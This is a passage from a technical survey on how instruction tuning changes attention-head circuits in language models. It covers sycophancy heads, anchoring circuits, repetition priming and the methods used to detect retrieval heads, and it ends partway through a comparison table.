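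In the label-swapped run, patching has almost no effect before layer 17, so the model begins to retrieve an answer there. In the deceptive run, the effect starts to rise around layer 12 because a set of early heads carries the user's opinion to the final token before the model has retrieved anything. In the instruct model, these opinion heads are unusually easy to interpret. The study kept only questions that the model answers sycophantically, and patching the four strongest heads reduces the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Eight of the top ten heads stay the same when the questions have no answer letters, when the user objects in a second turn, or when the user describes the wrong answer without using any of its words. Only four of the ten remain when the user just asks "Are you sure?".

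To find out whether tuning had created these heads, the researchers repeated the patching on the base model. The base model has no settled convention that "I" means the user in one place and the model in another, so they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)." and ended every prompt with "The answer is (". They used the same wording for the instruct model, so the two models' prompts differed only in the chat template.

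The late heads hardly changed, but the average effect of the instruct model's ten strongest early heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. The effects in the two versions correlate at 0.96 across all late heads and at 0.68 across the early heads.

Choosing those ten in the instruct model may have inflated the rise, but the correlations and regression slopes give a check that doesn't depend on any top ten. In an ordinary regression, the slope divided by the correlation is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The ratio of instruct to base is 1.33/0.68 = 1.96 for the early heads and 1.01/0.96 = 1.05 for the late ones, so the early heads' effects spread about twice as widely in the instruct model. The important early heads therefore probably do stand out more from the others after tuning, or at least after tuning with a chat template.

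The new wording may also let the model copy the answer. The user's statement, "The answer is (B).", matches the end of the prompt, "The answer is (", word for word up to the letter, so an induction head could supply the "B" by copying what followed the same words earlier. The researchers checked that none of the ten opinion heads is a typical induction head, but other heads could still be copying. If the base model relies more on such copying than the instruct model does, its opinion heads would account for a smaller part of the change in the answer, and tuning would appear to amplify them. Running the base model on opinions that share no words with the answer would test this, but the researchers used those prompts only on instruct models.

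### Readable maps of instruct models

Many of the clearest maps of attention heads come from instruct models. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other instruct models by whether they use the prompt or supply facts stored in the weights. They estimated how much each head contributed to the model's answer by propagating the answer's score backwards through the network, once with passages that contradict known facts and once without any passage. They labelled the 100 heads whose contribution rose most with the passages as in-context heads, and the 100 whose contribution fell most as parametric heads.

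The result looks orderly. The in-context heads include task heads, which process the instruction in the middle layers, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the passage in later layers. Removing 20 of these heads lowered recall, a measure of correct answers, by 14% to 64% depending on the setting, while removing random heads had little effect. Heads identified on one set of questions also worked on another.

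But Kahardipraja and colleagues studied only instruct models, because these did better at answering questions in preliminary tests. That is a good practical reason, since a circuit for question answering is hard to find in a model that answers badly. Without a base model for comparison, though, they can't rule out that the structure they mapped existed before tuning. Their method also always selects 100 heads of each kind, so it can't show whether tuning made either group smaller.

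Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, did include a base model. They attached to every head a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1 that scales the head's output, kept the model's own weights fixed, and trained the gates to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}).$$

The first term rewards gates that make the correct text $y$ likely after the prompt $x$. The second weakly pushes all the gates towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Nam and colleagues trained the gates once with each sign. A head that stays on even when its gate is pushed towards 0 is facilitating, because the task depends on it. A head that stays off even when its gate is pushed towards 1 is interfering. The gates of irrelevant heads move in whichever direction they are pushed.

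They repeated this with ten random seeds on each of four Llama models, including Llama-3.2-3B and its instruct version. The scores for each task had very similar distributions in all four, with an average correlation of 0.99 between models. (The models differ in size and have different numbers of heads, so these correlations must compare overall distributions. They don't show that the same heads kept the same roles.) In more detail, the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B compare as follows:

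| Percentage of heads | Syntax, base | Syntax, instruct | Common sense, base | Common sense, instruct | Maths, base | Maths, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating in all ten runs | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 24.6 | 18.3 |
| Facilitating in at least one run | 67.9 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
| Interfering in at least one run | 51.3 | 56.1 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 13.8 | 47.2 |

The first row could mean that tuning concentrates a task in fewer heads, or that the model contains several different sets of heads that can each do the task. In the second case, the gates may settle on a different set in each run, so few heads facilitate every time. The other rows fit the second explanation better. The share of heads that facilitate in at least one run shows no consistent fall, and on mathematics the share that interfere in at least one run more than triples. A head that helps in one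 run and interferes in another has no stable role to name. These results come from only one pair of models, but they count against the idea that tuning gives heads more distinct jobs.

In a second experiment, Nam and colleagues trained gates to preserve performance when a prompt states the task without examples and destroy it when the prompt only shows examples, and then did the reverse. They trained the gates on five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth, using only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates meant to preserve performance with examples lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The gates meant to preserve performance with instructions worked less cleanly, because accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%.

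Instructions and examples therefore seem to use partly separate heads. Someone who poses a task as an instruction can leave out the heads that work out the task from examples, but has to account for the heads that process the instruction. The circuit could end up smaller or larger. (The instruction prompts here also contained one example, so they don't isolate instructions completely.)

### Why a stronger signal need not mean a smaller circuit

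The main objection to the case for clearer circuits is that a strong signal is easier to detect, whether it comes from three heads or from thirty. Suppose a head's effect averages $\mu$ and varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ prompts, the average stands out from zero by

$$\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard errors. If an effect rises from 0.051 to 0.116 and $\sigma$ stays the same, this ratio becomes 2.3 times as large. A researcher could get the same improvement on the base model by using about five times as many prompts. In that case, tuning would save some computing time, but the base model's circuit would be no harder to understand.

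More prompts don't remove every kind of noise, because many other heads have small but real effects that don't average out. If tuning strengthens the important heads relative to that background, it becomes easier to decide which heads belong to the circuit. The wider spread of early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests something like this. But if tuning doubled the effects of thirty heads, the circuit would still have thirty heads. With a fixed cut-off it would even seem to grow, because heads that had been just below the cut-off would now pass it. Some ablation experiments also suggest that self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated head, is relatively weaker after tuning. This would make each head's effect look larger without changing the number of heads.

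The sycophancy results are weak evidence that the circuit became more concentrated. $\bar{\Delta}$ measures the share of the original answer that a patch restores, and its values for the ten opinion heads add up to 1.16 in the instruct model and 0.51 in the base model. These sums are only a rough guide because the heads' effects evidently overlap, since the total would otherwise not exceed 1. Still, they suggest that more of the opinion's influence passes through other heads in the base model. Some of those could be the three heads that are in the base model's own top ten but not the instruct model's.

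Patching heads one after another in both versions would be a much better test. If the base model needed ten or twenty heads to match the effect of four in the instruct model, tuning would have made the circuit smaller, but if four were enough in both, only the strength would have changed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports this test for instruct models only, and the results vary a good deal. Patching ten heads still left 18.6% of the answers sycophantic in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B-it, so instruction tuning does not reliably produce a set of opinion heads as small as the one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

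## The case that tuning makes circuits harder to find

Most of the evidence so far concerns which heads matter and how strongly, so it could miss other changes that tuning makes. Tuning could make a mechanism that used to act on every suitable prompt act only when something else in the context allows it. It could create a second route to an answer that competes with the first. Or it could change which components feed which, while the same heads remain the most important. A map of important heads could then look much the same before and after tuning, even though the base model's circuit no longer describes the instruct model.

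The way attribution patching scores heads shows how connections can change unnoticed. Because every later component reads what a head adds to the residual stream, the gradient at the head's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds, and the head's score is the sum of its edges' scores:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_u} L \;=\; \sum_{v}\,(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L.$$

Suppose a head has two important edges before tuning, one scoring 0.4 and the other 0.1. If tuning swaps the two values, the head still scores 0.5 and keeps its place in the ranking. Edge scores with opposite signs can also cancel, so a head with two strong edges may score close to zero. Base and instruct models can therefore share fewer edges than heads. Pandere and colleagues found this on prompts that contradict known facts, where the overlap was 0.39 to 0.61 for edges and 0.60 to 0.82 for heads.

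### Irrelevant numbers in multiple-choice questions

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman looked for the circuit behind anchoring, a bias in both people and language models in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruct versions.

Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options: the true value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one example, the true answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. Before each question, a sentence about a slot machine mentions one of the anchors. A matching control prompt replaces that number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. The model has to answer with a letter. Because models can favour certain letters or positions, each question appears with its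 options in four orders, which gives 400 pairs of prompts per anchor.

The measure is a logit difference,

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct letter}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor's letter}), \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{anchored}} - m_{\text{control}}.$$

A negative $\Delta m$ means that mentioning the anchor made the anchor's option more competitive. To check that $\Delta m$ tracks behaviour, the researchers also measured how far the model's average estimate moved, as a fraction of the range of the options.

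| Model | $\Delta m$, low anchor | $\Delta m$, high anchor | Shift in estimate, low | Shift in estimate, high | Questions where both anchors pull the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −1.28 | −2.29 | −0.112 | +0.134 | 93% |
| Qwen, instruct | −3.69 | −7.10 | −0.141 | +0.202 | 66% |
| Llama, base | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.035 | +0.042 | 85% |
| Llama, instruct | −0.78 | −1.41 | −0.063 | +0.023 | 58% |

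The effect on the logits is roughly three to six times as large after tuning, which on its own should make the circuit easier to detect. But the anchors' effect is also less consistent, and the logits can be a poorer guide to the behaviour. In Llama, the high anchor's effect on $m$ more than quadruples, while the shift in the estimate falls by almost half. Across questions, the correlation between the two drops from 0.75 to 0.18 (in Qwen, only from 0.73 to 0.60). Even a perfect circuit for $m$ would therefore explain little of how high anchors affect Llama's instruct version.

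### How much of the effect the circuits recover

Owusu and colleagues scored nodes (heads and feed-forward blocks) and edges twice, with plain attribution patching and with integrated gradients, its averaged-gradient version. They built circuits from the highest-scoring 0.1% of nodes or edges, then 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model. Faithfulness is again the share of the gap between the two prompts that a circuit recovers. Here the gap is measured in $m$, and the control prompt is the clean one. The summary score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, with each faithfulness value limited to between 0 and 1.

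| Method | Anchor | Qwen, base | Qwen, instruct | Llama, base | Llama, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, plain | low | 0.361 | 0.375 | 0.636 | 0.659 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | low | 0.705 | 0.650 | 0.714 | 0.657 |
| Edges, plain | low | 0.939 | 0.862 | 0.958 | 0.840 |
| Edges, integrated gradients | low | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Nodes, plain | high | 0.490 | 0.455 | 0.671 | 0.459 |
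| Nodes, integrated gradients | high | 0.657 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.602 |
| Edges, plain | high | 0.923 | 0.844 | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| Edges, integrated gradients | high | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.971 | 0.953 |

The plain scores for low anchors fit the argument well. After tuning, edge recovery falls from 0.939 to 0.862 in Qwen and from 0.958 to 0.840 in Llama. Node recovery rises slightly in both models, so a researcher who scored only nodes would have missed the decline.

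However, most of the fall in edge recovery disappears with integrated gradients, which keep every edge score above 0.91. Averaged over both families and both anchors, tuning lowers edge recovery by 0.078 with the plain method and by 0.012 with integrated gradients. Most of the fall therefore comes from a flaw in the plain method and is weak evidence about how the instruct models are organised.

The larger effect on the logits may be what causes the fault. Plain attribution patching uses the slope at the control prompt to predict the effect of a full swap. This straight-line prediction tends to get worse the further the swap moves the model, and tuning made the swap's effect several times larger. If this explanation is right, a stronger signal can make a circuit harder to find with the method that needs the least compute, whereas the case for clearer circuits assumes the opposite. Owusu and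 colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Small circuits in the instruct models

A ranking can get a high summary score even if its small circuits fail. The score is the area under a curve plotted against circuit size, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of it. A ranking whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% and everything from 10% upwards would still score 0.925. This matters because small circuits are the only ones anyone could hope to understand. In the smaller models that Pandere and colleagues studied, even 5% of the edges would be more than 4,000.

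Owusu and colleagues also report faithfulness size by size for circuits found with one anchor and tested with the other in the same model. The following values use integrated gradients and average the two directions:

| Share of edges kept | Qwen, base | Qwen, instruct | Llama, base | Llama, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.365 | 0.025 | 0.349 | 0.105 |
| 2% | 0.545 | 0.387 | 0.491 | 0.126 |
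| 5% | 0.990 | 0.730 | 0.782 | 0.724 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.805 | 0.843 |
| 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.973 |

Circuits of up to 5% recover less of the effect in both instruct models than in their base models, but the difference is gone by 20%. This is stronger evidence than the fall in the plain edge scores that tuning makes circuits harder to find, because it comes from the more reliable method. But the test is demanding, since a circuit can fail it just because the two anchors use somewhat different edges. When the researchers tested 5% circuits on the same anchor they used to find them, only one of the four comparisons showed a clear drop, with Llama's low-anchor circuit recovering 0.678 of the effect before tuning and 0.408 after.

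The 5% circuit that Owusu and colleagues found with high anchors in Llama's instruct version recovers 0.807 of the low-anchor effect, about twice as much as the 5% circuit they found with low anchors. The low-anchor circuit scored low because the method ranked the wrong edges highest. That makes the circuit harder to find, but it doesn't show that the behaviour had spread over more edges.

### Running one version's circuit in the other

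When Owusu and colleagues compared the top 5% of edges in the base and instruct versions, 64% to 66% were the same, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 to 0.49. Swapping the low anchor for the high one within a single model changes the top edges nearly as much (66% to 71% shared, an overlap of 0.49 to 0.55). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of one task within one model. The overlap between base and instruct versions is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that tuning changed the circuit.

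Coarser descriptions of the circuit hardly change at all. The important edges start mostly in the middle and later layers in both versions of Qwen, and earlier in both versions of Llama. Edges between attention heads and feed-forward blocks make up about 30% of the top edges in Qwen and 19% in Llama, before and after tuning. (A map that includes only heads would leave all of these out.)

Overlap doesn't show whether one version's circuit works in the other, so the researchers tested this directly. The table gives faithfulness for circuits with 5% of the edges. Values aren't capped at 1, and a value above 1 means the circuit overshoots the gap it should recover. Random sets of edges score about zero.

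| Tested in | Anchor in the test | Model's own circuit | Other version's circuit, same anchor | Other version's circuit, other anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | low | 0.917 | 0.291 | 0.777 |
| Qwen, instruct | low | 0.890 | 1.863 | 1.044 |
| Llama, base | low | 0.678 | 0.405 | 0.667 |
| Llama, instruct | low | 0.408 | 0.166 | 0.540 |
| Qwen, base | high | 0.998 | 1.103 | 0.442 |
| Qwen, instruct | high | 1.066 | 0.875 | 1.038 |
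| Llama, base | high | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.561 |
| Llama, instruct | high | 0.864 | 0.571 | 0.568 |

With high anchors, the other version's circuit works nearly as well as the model's own in three of the four cases, but with low anchors it doesn't. The circuit from Qwen's instruct version recovers only 0.291 of the effect in the base model, while the base model's circuit overshoots by 86% in the instruct version. Owusu and colleagues call this transfer "less reliable" and advise anyone who designs an intervention on one version to recheck it on the other.

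They also summarised transfer over all circuit sizes. The other version's circuits score between 0.903 and 0.985, about the same as the models' own circuits (0.915 to 0.971). The summary makes transfer at small sizes look better than it is, partly because it gives those sizes little weight and partly because it caps values at 1, so an overshoot of 86% counts as perfect.

In all four low-anchor tests, the other version's high-anchor circuit came closer to 1 than its low-anchor circuit did. In Llama's base model, for example, the instruct version's high-anchor circuit recovers 0.667 of the low-anchor effect, and its low-anchor circuit only 0.405. If tuning had moved the connections, changing the anchor as well as the version should have made transfer worse, or at best left it the same. The instruct models' low-anchor circuits are also unreliable in the models they came from, where Qwen's recovers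 only 0.461 of the high-anchor effect. Some of the poor transfer is therefore probably due to poor rankings. The study has only two model pairs and one dataset, and it gives no error ranges for these scores. Pandere and colleagues also point out that this family of methods has known problems with variance.

### Edges that shift during arithmetic training

The main source for the claim that fine-tuning keeps a circuit's nodes but changes its edges is *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, by Xu Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They argued that earlier studies had mostly chosen tasks the base model could already do, which left fine-tuning little to change, so they trained models on mathematics that the models did badly at first. Full fine-tuning of Pythia-1.4B raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from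 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

At the start and at ten checkpoints during training, they used integrated gradients to extract a circuit from the top 5% of edges. They then calculated the average number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next, as a percentage of the number in the initial circuit. This rate of change was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. Edges changed most in the middle layers, new nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers stayed almost the same. The pattern held for GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, whether they trained all the weights or used methods that train only a few.

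Some of this difference follows from how circuits are built, because a node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a head loses nine of its ten edges and gains nine others, that counts as 18 edge changes and no node changes. Even random variation in the scores would therefore make edges look less stable than nodes. The rate also adds up the changes between checkpoints, so an edge counts each time it crosses the cut-off, even if it ends where it began.

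A second experiment suggests that the edge changes are more than noise. Xu Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again with LoRA, giving more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. This reached 82.7% accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random, and 92.2% compared with 81.7% on number sequences. Training the layers with the most edge changes thus seems to matter for the task, although this doesn't show that any particular edge does.

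This evidence is indirect for instruction tuning, mainly because the training was so narrow. Each model practised one kind of problem until it became much better at it, whereas instruction tuning covers many kinds of request and may barely affect the task whose circuit is being studied. Developers don't train models for anchoring, for instance. A circuit from a model that gets 16% of answers right may also reflect an unsuccessful attempt at the task, so a change in its connections once the model succeeds is not surprising.

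The old list of edges was out of date after fine-tuning, but the new circuits were no harder to find. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks both before and throughout training, and the one exception (77.5%, on addition and subtraction) was measured before any fine-tuning.

### Mechanisms that act only under some conditions

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions of this kind in OLMo-2, a family of open models with public versions from before and after each stage of post-training. They saved the residual stream at the last token of an instruction, such as one asking whether an animal can fly, and inserted it into a run whose prompt contained only the animal. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the saved state evidently carries the task. From a further analysis, they concluded that these states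 select which later pathways process the question. Base models form similar states, but the researchers concluded that the states select pathways only after instruction tuning.

They also found that inserting the state at two layers together often helped much more than the two separate effects would suggest. If one component has an effect only when another is active, a method that patches components one at a time will underrate both. This could hide a condition that tuning has added. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same kind of interaction in the base models, so the problem doesn't begin with tuning. (Their main measure, one divided by the answer's rank, also exaggerates it, because moving from rank 100 to rank 10 adds only 0.09 while moving from rank 10 to first adds 0.9. They report a similar pattern in the logits, though, which this objection doesn't affect.)

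There is also behavioural evidence of added conditions. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang studied repetition priming, the effect of having processed a word before on processing it again. Models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. Priming is the change from the first to the fourth appearance in

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect}).$$

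In all seven base models, repetition helped a great deal (+5.04 to +6.89), and the number of words in between made no difference. In the eight instruct models it generally helped less, and in most of them the benefit shrank as the gap grew. In two it did harm. The Qwen2.5 family shows how this changes with size:

| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +5.18 | +5.59 | +5.52 | +5.32 |
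| Instruct | +3.78 | +3.31 | +2.31 | −4.14 |

Priming was also weaker in the instruct models on a second task, filling in the last word of a sentence, although it never became negative on average.

Ren and Wang then replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with dots and kept the repeated words. Priming in the base models fell to +0.70 on average but stayed positive. It became negative in seven of the eight instruct models, and in the eighth at longer gaps. In the instruct models, the benefit of seeing a word again seems to depend on also seeing how the word was classified. This behavior is consistent with an added condition in the circuit, but many different circuits could produce it. The chat template could also contribute. Ren and Wang got the same contrast with three wordings of the task on Llama, but they always used the template for the instruct version and not for the base model.

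Their attention measurements give more direct evidence about the mechanism. Most base models and most instruct models attend to earlier appearances of the word more than chance would predict. In base models, stronger attention correlates with stronger priming, but in instruct models the correlation is close to zero (below 0.12 in absolute value). So even if a researcher found heads in both versions that attend to earlier appearances, those heads might not have the same function.

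Ren and Wang tested this by ablating the ten heads whose attention best predicted priming:

| Model | No ablation | Ten selected heads | Ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | +6.89 | +2.62 | +6.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | +2.05 | +1.97 | +2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | +5.52 | +1.84 | +5.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | +2.31 | +2.14 | +2.25 |

The selected heads clearly cause much of the priming in the base models. After ablation, the base models show about as much priming as the intact instruct models, as if tuning had already removed these heads' effect on the answer. Ren and Wang believe that instruct models still retrieve the earlier appearance, but something later in the model filters the result before it can affect the answer.

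The null result in the instruct models is harder to interpret. Since attention hardly predicts priming there, a ranking based on that relationship may pick ten heads almost arbitrarily, and ablating them would do little even if other heads carried the effect. Ablating the base model's ten heads in the instruct model would avoid this problem. Patching those heads' outputs from the base model into the instruct model would also test where the change occurs. Priming should rise if tuning weakened the heads themselves, and stay low if a later component filters their output. Ren and Wang report neither experiment and leave open what does the filtering. They suggest that the models might be resolving a conflict between the earlier context and the current question, or that post-training might have taught them to avoid repetition.

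## How retrieval heads are detected, and whether tuning reorganises them

Ren and Wang's rule for picking heads may have worked only in base models. Any claim that tuning moves a function from some heads to others also depends on the rule used to pick the heads. This is a particular problem for retrieval heads, because researchers detect them with several rules that can give very different lists for the same model.

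### Counting copied tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the original detector in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, using the needle-in-a-haystack test. This test hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One of their needles recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco.

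While the model writes its answer, the detector checks every head at every new token. A head copies a token if the token occurs in the needle and the head's highest attention weight falls on that same token there. If $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the needle, the head's retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}.$$

Suppose the hidden answer has ten tokens and the model reproduces all of them. At six of those steps, a head's highest attention weight falls on the token of the answer that the model is about to write, and at the other four it falls on the start of the prompt. The head scores 6/10 = 0.6. The score doesn't depend on whether the highest weight was 0.9 or 0.2, or on how much the head added to the right token's logit.

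Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. The average doesn't distinguish a head that copies a fifth of the needle in every test from one that copies the whole needle in one test out of five and nothing in the others. Both score 0.2, so Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copies at least one token. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads did so in every test, while whether the others did depended on the content.

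These heads affect the answer. Masking the top 20 in the same model lowered accuracy on the needle test to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when 20 random heads were masked. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by about 9 points, and masking 100 lowered them by about 23. So the detector finds heads that matter beyond the artificial test, but it can only find them using questions whose answers repeat the text word for word.

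### Adding up attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head copy anything. Their score measures how much attention the head sends from the question $q$ to the passages $D^*$ that contain the evidence:

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}.$$

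Here $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the head's attention weight from a question token to a passage token. If a question's four tokens put 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 of their attention on the right passage, the head scores 1.2/4 = 0.3 on that question. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so a head can score well even if the answer would paraphrase the passage.

Some heads attend to a certain part of the prompt whatever the question is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, correct for this by measuring the attention again with an uninformative question and subtracting the result. If $u_h^{(i)}$ is the head's attention to the evidence in example $i$, and $u_h^{(i,\varnothing)}$ is the same quantity with the uninformative question, the corrected score is

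$$s_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_h^{(i)} - u_h^{(i,\varnothing)}\right).$$

Zhang and colleagues selected their heads using only 70 questions about long chat histories. Masking the top 32 of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copy-based heads did much less damage, even though the researchers had selected those heads on the needle test itself.

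The new score accounts for only part of the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues also used more realistic examples. They separated the effects of the two changes by using the attention of different sets of heads to find relevant passages in chat histories. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages found with each set.

| How the heads were selected | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
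|---|---|---|
| Copy-based score, needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused score, needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused score, chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Query-focused scoring measures attention from the question's tokens, so it can miss a head that attends to the passage only once the model is writing the answer. It also records where a head attends but not what information the head moves from there.

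### Measuring what a head writes

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by their effect on the right answer's logit. Suppose the model is about to write the correct token $y$. In the notation used earlier for an attention head, position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\,(\mathbf{x}_j W_V W_O)\cdot\mathbf{u}_y,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on that position and $\mathbf{u}_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $y$. A head can attend strongly to the right phrase and still get a score near zero, if what it writes has nothing to do with the answer.

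The next step compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$ tokens, the head's score at this step is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j.$$

The factor in front of the second sum scales the total for the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but typical values for a needle of 12 tokens in a context of 3,000, where the right answer is "Yuki". The head puts only 0.08 of its attention on the word "Kiasma" in the needle, yet this adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". All 12 needle tokens together add 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The final score averages over all the answer tokens in the tests the model gets right.

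Gema and colleagues tested the detector on questions whose answers require understanding the needle instead of copying it. On such questions, the top head's copy-based score falls from 0.97 to 0.03, far below the threshold of 0.1, so a researcher using the original detector could conclude that the model has few retrieval heads or none. To compare the detectors, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with an average, which makes their attention independent of the question. They then measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

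| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | Match with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by logit contribution | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by attention alone, with the same comparison between needle and other text | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by copying, selected on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by copying, selected on the harder questions | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating heads selected by attention alone does far more damage than ablating those selected by the copy-based detector, so most of the improvement over that detector comes from dropping the exact-match requirement. Measuring what heads write improves detection further in Qwen3-8B, but not in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads selected by attention alone lowered the score to 0.118, while ablating 20 selected by logit contribution lowered it only to 0.369. On questions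 that combine facts from several paragraphs, ablating copy-based heads did the most damage in three of the six models.

The logit-contribution score also leaves out indirect effects. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads would probably score close to zero, because they affect the answer by changing where the name mover heads attend. The score therefore favours late layers, where heads write directly to the output. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten heads with the top ten by activation patching, which does include indirect effects. The two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore advise treating the selected heads as important as a group, without assuming that each one is essential.

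### Scoring one token at a time

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, keep the copying criterion but don't average it. At step $t$, let $i^*$ be the position with the head's highest attention weight and $\hat{y}_t$ the token the model is about to write. The score is

$$S_t(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i^* \text{ is in the needle and its token is } \hat{y}_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

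The head in the earlier example, with an average score of 0.6, would score 1 at six steps and 0 at the other four. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 13 heads are active at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 are active at some point. The sets of active heads at consecutive steps have an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.28.

Nearly all the heads active at any one step come from a fixed list of the top 100. Lin and colleagues concluded instead that the active heads don't just rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool, because the Jaccard overlap between the active heads and the fixed list falls from 0.35 for the top 20 to 0.12 for the top 100. But this overlap has to be small when one list is much longer than the other. Even if all 13 active heads were always among the top 100, it would be only 13/100 = 0.13, so the observed 0.12 is close to the maximum. In this model, about a tenth of the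 heads do almost all of the copying, and different heads within that group are active from token to token.

In the ablation experiment, Lin and colleagues first ran each step normally to see which heads were copying the next token, then masked those heads and ran the step again. This damaged retrieval much more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison favours the dynamic method, because it masks exactly the heads that are about to copy the right token, whereas a fixed list always includes some that are inactive at that step. The result still shows that a head with a low average score can matter at a particular token. But the dynamic method misses paraphrase, as the original does, and for questions that require reasoning, Lin and colleagues instead scored heads by the share of attention that goes to the supporting facts.

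### How far the detectors disagree

In the clearest comparison, Zhang and colleagues set the top 32 heads from their own detector against the top 32 from a copying-based detector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two lists share eight heads (a Jaccard overlap of 8/56 = 0.14), while two random lists of this length would share about one. The detectors therefore agree more than chance would predict, but differ on most of their top heads.

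*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) shows that even two similar rules for detecting retrieval heads can give different results. One measures how often a head's highest attention weight falls on the needle just before the answer. The other supplies the correct answer and measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The following table compares these results with the variation from changing only the questions.

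| Model | What differs between the two lists | Heads per list | Shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | copy-based or query-focused | 32 | 8 | 0.14 |
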